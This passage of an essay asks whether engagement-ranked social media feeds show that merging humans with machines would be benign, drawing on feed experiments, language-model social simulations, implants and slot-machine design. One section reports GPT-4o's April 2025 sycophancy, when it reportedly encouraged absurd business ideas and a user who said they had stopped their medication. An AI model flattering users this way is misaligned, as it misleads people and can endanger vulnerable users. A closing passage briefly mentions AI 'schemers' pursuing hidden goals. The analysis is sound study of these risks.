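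### Is the company at fault, and not the machine?

A feed that keeps people watching does what its owner wants. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of language model alignment at OpenAI, defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", as quoted in jasmi.news. If H is the company, the woman's video app is aligned, and the fault lies with whoever decided to maximize viewing time. On this view, we can learn about companies funded by advertising from feeds, but nothing about machines.

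In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept much of this diagnosis. They write that a system perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions can still lead to bad outcomes if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. They also describe how information about a user's interests is lost as it moves up through a company. Her desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

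This explains the second premise without rebutting it. The machine was closely integrated with its users but served somebody else. An advocate who replies that integration would have worked under better owners has added a condition to the claim, and success may depend mostly on that condition rather than on integration.

Better motives might not be enough either. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a company that wants happy users still misleads itself if it can observe only how much they view. The researchers who ran the Bluesky experiment had no advertisers, but their engagement-ranked feed showed people more moral outrage than a chronological one did. A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to maximize viewing time, but it needs people to renew, and they may renew a service they wish they used less.

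The objection does matter for choosing a remedy. If the owner's goals are the problem, making the recommender serve those goals better will not help users and could make things worse.

### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

Feeds could fail their users in some respects and still serve them well overall. People who left Facebook for six weeks became only slightly happier. Three months with a chronological feed did not measurably change users' polarization. Estimates of a single platform's dollar value to Americans are well above the estimated cost of self-control problems. Nearly everybody would prefer YouTube's recommendations to videos picked at random from the whole site.

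Whether this answers the argument depends on the standard of comparison.

| Alternative | How engagement ranking compares |
|---|---|
| Random items | Almost certainly better for most users |
| The newest posts from followed accounts | On Twitter, slightly preferred overall but not for political tweets |
| Items that fit users' "ideal" preferences | In the news-article experiment, recommendations based on "actual" preferences were more enjoyable but left people feeling less well off |
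| No platform for anyone | Disputed, since many students would pay for everybody to leave |

Random selection is a very low standard, since a recommender could beat it and still serve its users badly. The dollar estimates cover the whole platform, and much of that value comes from friends, videos and news that would still be there if the company changed the order in which it shows them.

However, the objection succeeds against one version of the argument. If "benign" means only that people are better off with a machine than without it, feeds may well be benign. The second premise would still be true, but it would not support the conclusion.

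That definition has a drawback for the advocate. In the earlier model of a user with impulsive and reflective sides, tempting posts could reduce the value of a visit almost to nothing and still leave her slightly better off than without the app. A merger that was benign only in this sense could deprive people of nearly everything they might have gained from it.

### Would people do this to each other anyway?

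People follow those they agree with and share what makes them angry, and they might do both on any network, so critics may be blaming the algorithm for what is really human nature. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, investigated this by simulating a platform with 500 users, each run by a language model with a persona based on a respondent to a large American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

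The simulated network soon developed familiar problems. Only about 8 percent of the links among Democrats and Republicans crossed party lines. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80 percent of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. But their basic platform had a simple form of both. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and the platform favoured strangers' posts that had attracted many reposts.

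Only one of their six proposed reforms removed this selection entirely, by showing strangers' posts in chronological order. The parties stayed as separate as before, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. Both results support the objection. But attention became much less concentrated. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and 1 if one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Popularity ranking had therefore caused much of the inequality, but not the partisan separation.

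Another reform favoured posts that a classifier rated as empathetic or well reasoned. It weakened the association between partisanship and influence and raised the share of links across party lines to about 13 percent. But it also concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts. Larooij and Törnberg made the reforms more extreme than a real company would, so they regard the modest improvements as upper limits.

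All this assumes that the simulated users behave like people. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos tested that assumption with the same framework in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026). They kept the platform fixed and deleted lines from the personas, such as "You are a strong Democrat" and lists of the people and groups that a user loved or hated. With the full personas, almost no links connected users from different parties. Without the party labels and the love and hate lists, the share of cross-party links rose towards the 21.5 percent that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter. Deleting the same lines only from the public profiles that other users saw made little difference.

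Much of the separation in the simulation therefore came from how the researchers had described the users. Surveys collect people's views even on topics they don't care about, and a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. Users with full personas attributed nearly every good trait to their own party and nearly every bad one to the other before they had met anyone on the platform. No version of the personas matched all the available evidence about real people, so the deletions show how sensitive the result is to the personas but not which result is correct.

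Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a similar fragility in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They gave language models the same persona in different formats and had each model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in one model, but by only 1 point in another.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation with 13,835 users. Adding verified news to their feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of real people, and of similar size for the amount of news added, so simulations can sometimes be accurate. Moving news higher up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news or attaching a celebrity's name did. This suggests that the order of posts matters a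 good deal, even if human nature does too.

Experiments on real people avoid the problem of personas. In the audit of Twitter, the same users with the same follows would have seen considerably angrier tweets under the engagement ranking than in chronological order. Their psychology was the same in both cases, so the ranking must have contributed to the difference.

If the objection were entirely right and the harm came from how people react to one another, the case would count more strongly against the integration claim. Two of the ways closeness might help, correction and shared values, depend on human reactions guiding the machine toward good outcomes. If people readily share what enrages them, a machine that learns from what they share will learn that tendency too.

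### Would a true merger be different?

A phone stays outside the body, and its owner can put it down, but advocates of merging have a closer connection in mind. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company was backing a brain-computer interface laboratory whose long-term mission is "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". OpenAI expects such interfaces to let people express their intentions more directly. If feeds go wrong because they learn only from clicks, a device that could detect intentions might do better.

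A closer connection might help if its signals could distinguish wanting to continue from being unable to stop. But the closeness of a connection does not determine who benefits. The philosophers Timms and Spurrett make this point about the tools people think with in *Hostile Scaffolding*. They use "scaffolding" for any external structure that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a wall planner that makes it easier to find a free afternoon. Scaffolding is deep when the structure does much of the thinking, and hostile when it undermines its user's interests and serves someone else's. It can be both, because depth and hostility vary independently.

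Their main example is slot machines. On an old mechanical machine, a player could watch the reels and estimate the odds fairly well. On a modern one, a computer determines the result and the reels display it. Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. The player would estimate the odds of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 8,000 (20³). But if the computer selects from 200 hidden positions for each reel, only one of which produces the symbol, the real odds are 1 in 8 million. The player has let the machine do part of his reasoning, and it misleads him in the casino's favour.

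Casinos have also used detailed knowledge of individual players. Timms and Spurrett describe a system from 2005 that estimated how much each player could lose before giving up, and sent a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers shortly before that point. Players disliked the interruption, so casinos turned to less obtrusive rewards, such as free credits delivered through the machine. A system that knew less about the players could not have timed its offers so well. Timms and Spurrett think social media apps can exploit the same decision about whether to stop or continue.

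Biology also gives reason for caution about basing optimism on symbiosis. ScienceAlert defines a parasite as a species that benefits from a close relationship with a host it harms. Head lice, for example, depend completely on humans, but they give humans no benefit and make them itch.

In Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), Rachael Brown argues that some phone apps have become parasitic in this sense. The comparison cannot show how much harm they do, but she draws a useful lesson from evolution, which is that restoring a mutually beneficial relationship requires the ability to detect exploitation and respond to it. She notes that people already rely on their phones for memory and navigation, which makes it hard to stop using them. An implant that took over more of a person's thinking would be even harder to give up.

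A company can abandon a device that is inside someone's body. More than 350 people received the Argus II, an artificial retina made by Second Sight. According to Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company*, the company began phasing it out in 2019, and financial trouble then sped up the process, leaving people with obsolete devices in their eyes. Nobody was optimizing against these patients, but even such close integration with the technology did not secure them lasting support.

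An advocate can still object that none of these cases is a true merger, in which person and machine would share a single set of goals and there would be no other party to exploit anyone. Nobody has built one, so no existing evidence can refute the claim that it would be benign. But the shared goals would be what made it benign, and the advocate would have to explain why closer contact should produce them. A company that designs and updates an implant would still be a separate party that could exploit the user.

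### Would a more capable machine know better?

Feeds are crude compared with current AI, and a system that understood people might serve what they want on reflection. Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) expresses this hope in its subtitle, which tells readers they are what they say they are, "not just what you click". The woman with the video app could tell a language model that she wants recipes and is tired of quarrels. Researchers have already used such models to re-rank feeds by the values people choose, so the objection is right that greater capability can remove one obstacle.

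But a system can understand what people want without acting on it. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had become extremely flattering. According to jasmi.news, they tested it by pitching absurd business ideas and by saying they had stopped taking their medication and believed they were Jesus, and it kept encouraging them. The article attributes this to ordinary product development, in which a company tests new versions and releases those that raise numbers such as "thumbs up" reactions. GPT-4o could no doubt have written a sensible essay on the dangers of flattery, but its training had rewarded approval.

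In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) see this as a general problem. Developers train chatbots largely on ratings and comparisons of individual answers, which assumes that what users prefer at the time reliably indicates what will benefit them later. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. They also cite research suggesting that flattering answers can make people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. They review possible harms without measuring how common these are, and they say that training is only one of the causes.

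The GPT-4o episode is also somewhat encouraging. OpenAI made the model less flattering within weeks, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop giving angry reactions extra weight. OpenAI may have acted faster partly because flattery is easy to see. Anyone could post a ridiculous answer, but no single user could have seen that Facebook was favouring posts that made people angry. Slower harms from chatbots, such as a doctor's fading skills, would be as hard to notice as those from a feed.

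### What feeds cannot show about advanced AI

Concluding from feeds that advanced AI will be harmful would be the opposite mistake. One harmful case does not show that every later machine will be harmful, and later machines differ from feeds in important ways. For example, Altman wrote in 2025 that the year had brought agents capable of "real cognitive work", which no feed does.

| | Typical feed | Advanced AI agent |
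|---|---|---|
| Planning | Predicts the user's next responses, though a few systems look further ahead | Can pursue a goal through many steps |
| Autonomy | Chooses among posts that people wrote | Can write software, send messages and take actions that nobody listed in advance |
| Reversibility | The company can change the ranking quickly, though some effects remain | Some actions may be impossible to undo |

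Of these differences, only reversibility clearly makes advanced AI more worrying, because people learned what they know about feeds by letting them run for years and then measuring the results. The other differences could raise or lower the risk. A system that plans further ahead could find harmful strategies that a feed would miss, but it could also predict that a strategy would drive its users away. Greater autonomy lets a machine do more damage, but it also lets the machine stop to ask what its user really wants.

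Feeds also provide no evidence about whether a machine would resist correction. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the software ranked posts using the new weight, and all the obstacles to the change had come from people.

A story by the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, retold by jasmi.news, helps separate the two worries. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion dollars and has to hire an adult to manage her life. Some applicants are saints who care about her long-term welfare, some are sycophants who will do whatever wins her approval today, and some are schemers who want the money for themselves. She is too young to tell them apart in an interview. Feeds resemble the sycophants, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Feeds are not known to scheme, so people who fear that advanced AI will pursue hidden goals need other evidence.

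In his interview with Crockett, Agüera y Arcas says that anxiety about runaway malign AI reveals more about human psychology than about real dangers, which he says include nuclear weapons and climate change. He bases this on the point that today's AI was trained on human language. Feeds cannot confirm or refute his view, since their algorithms were trained mostly on clicks and viewing times.

Feeds are a close precedent for AI systems developed under similar conditions, such as a chatbot that a company trains on its users' approval, keeping the version that brings them back. They are a more distant precedent for an agent that writes software and has to pass tests. The writer at jasmi.news raises a concern about both kinds of system, which is that AI companies have strong reasons to make their models controllable but little reason to support limits on their own market power. Better control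 over a machine helps whoever sets its objective, and users have seldom set the objectives of feeds.
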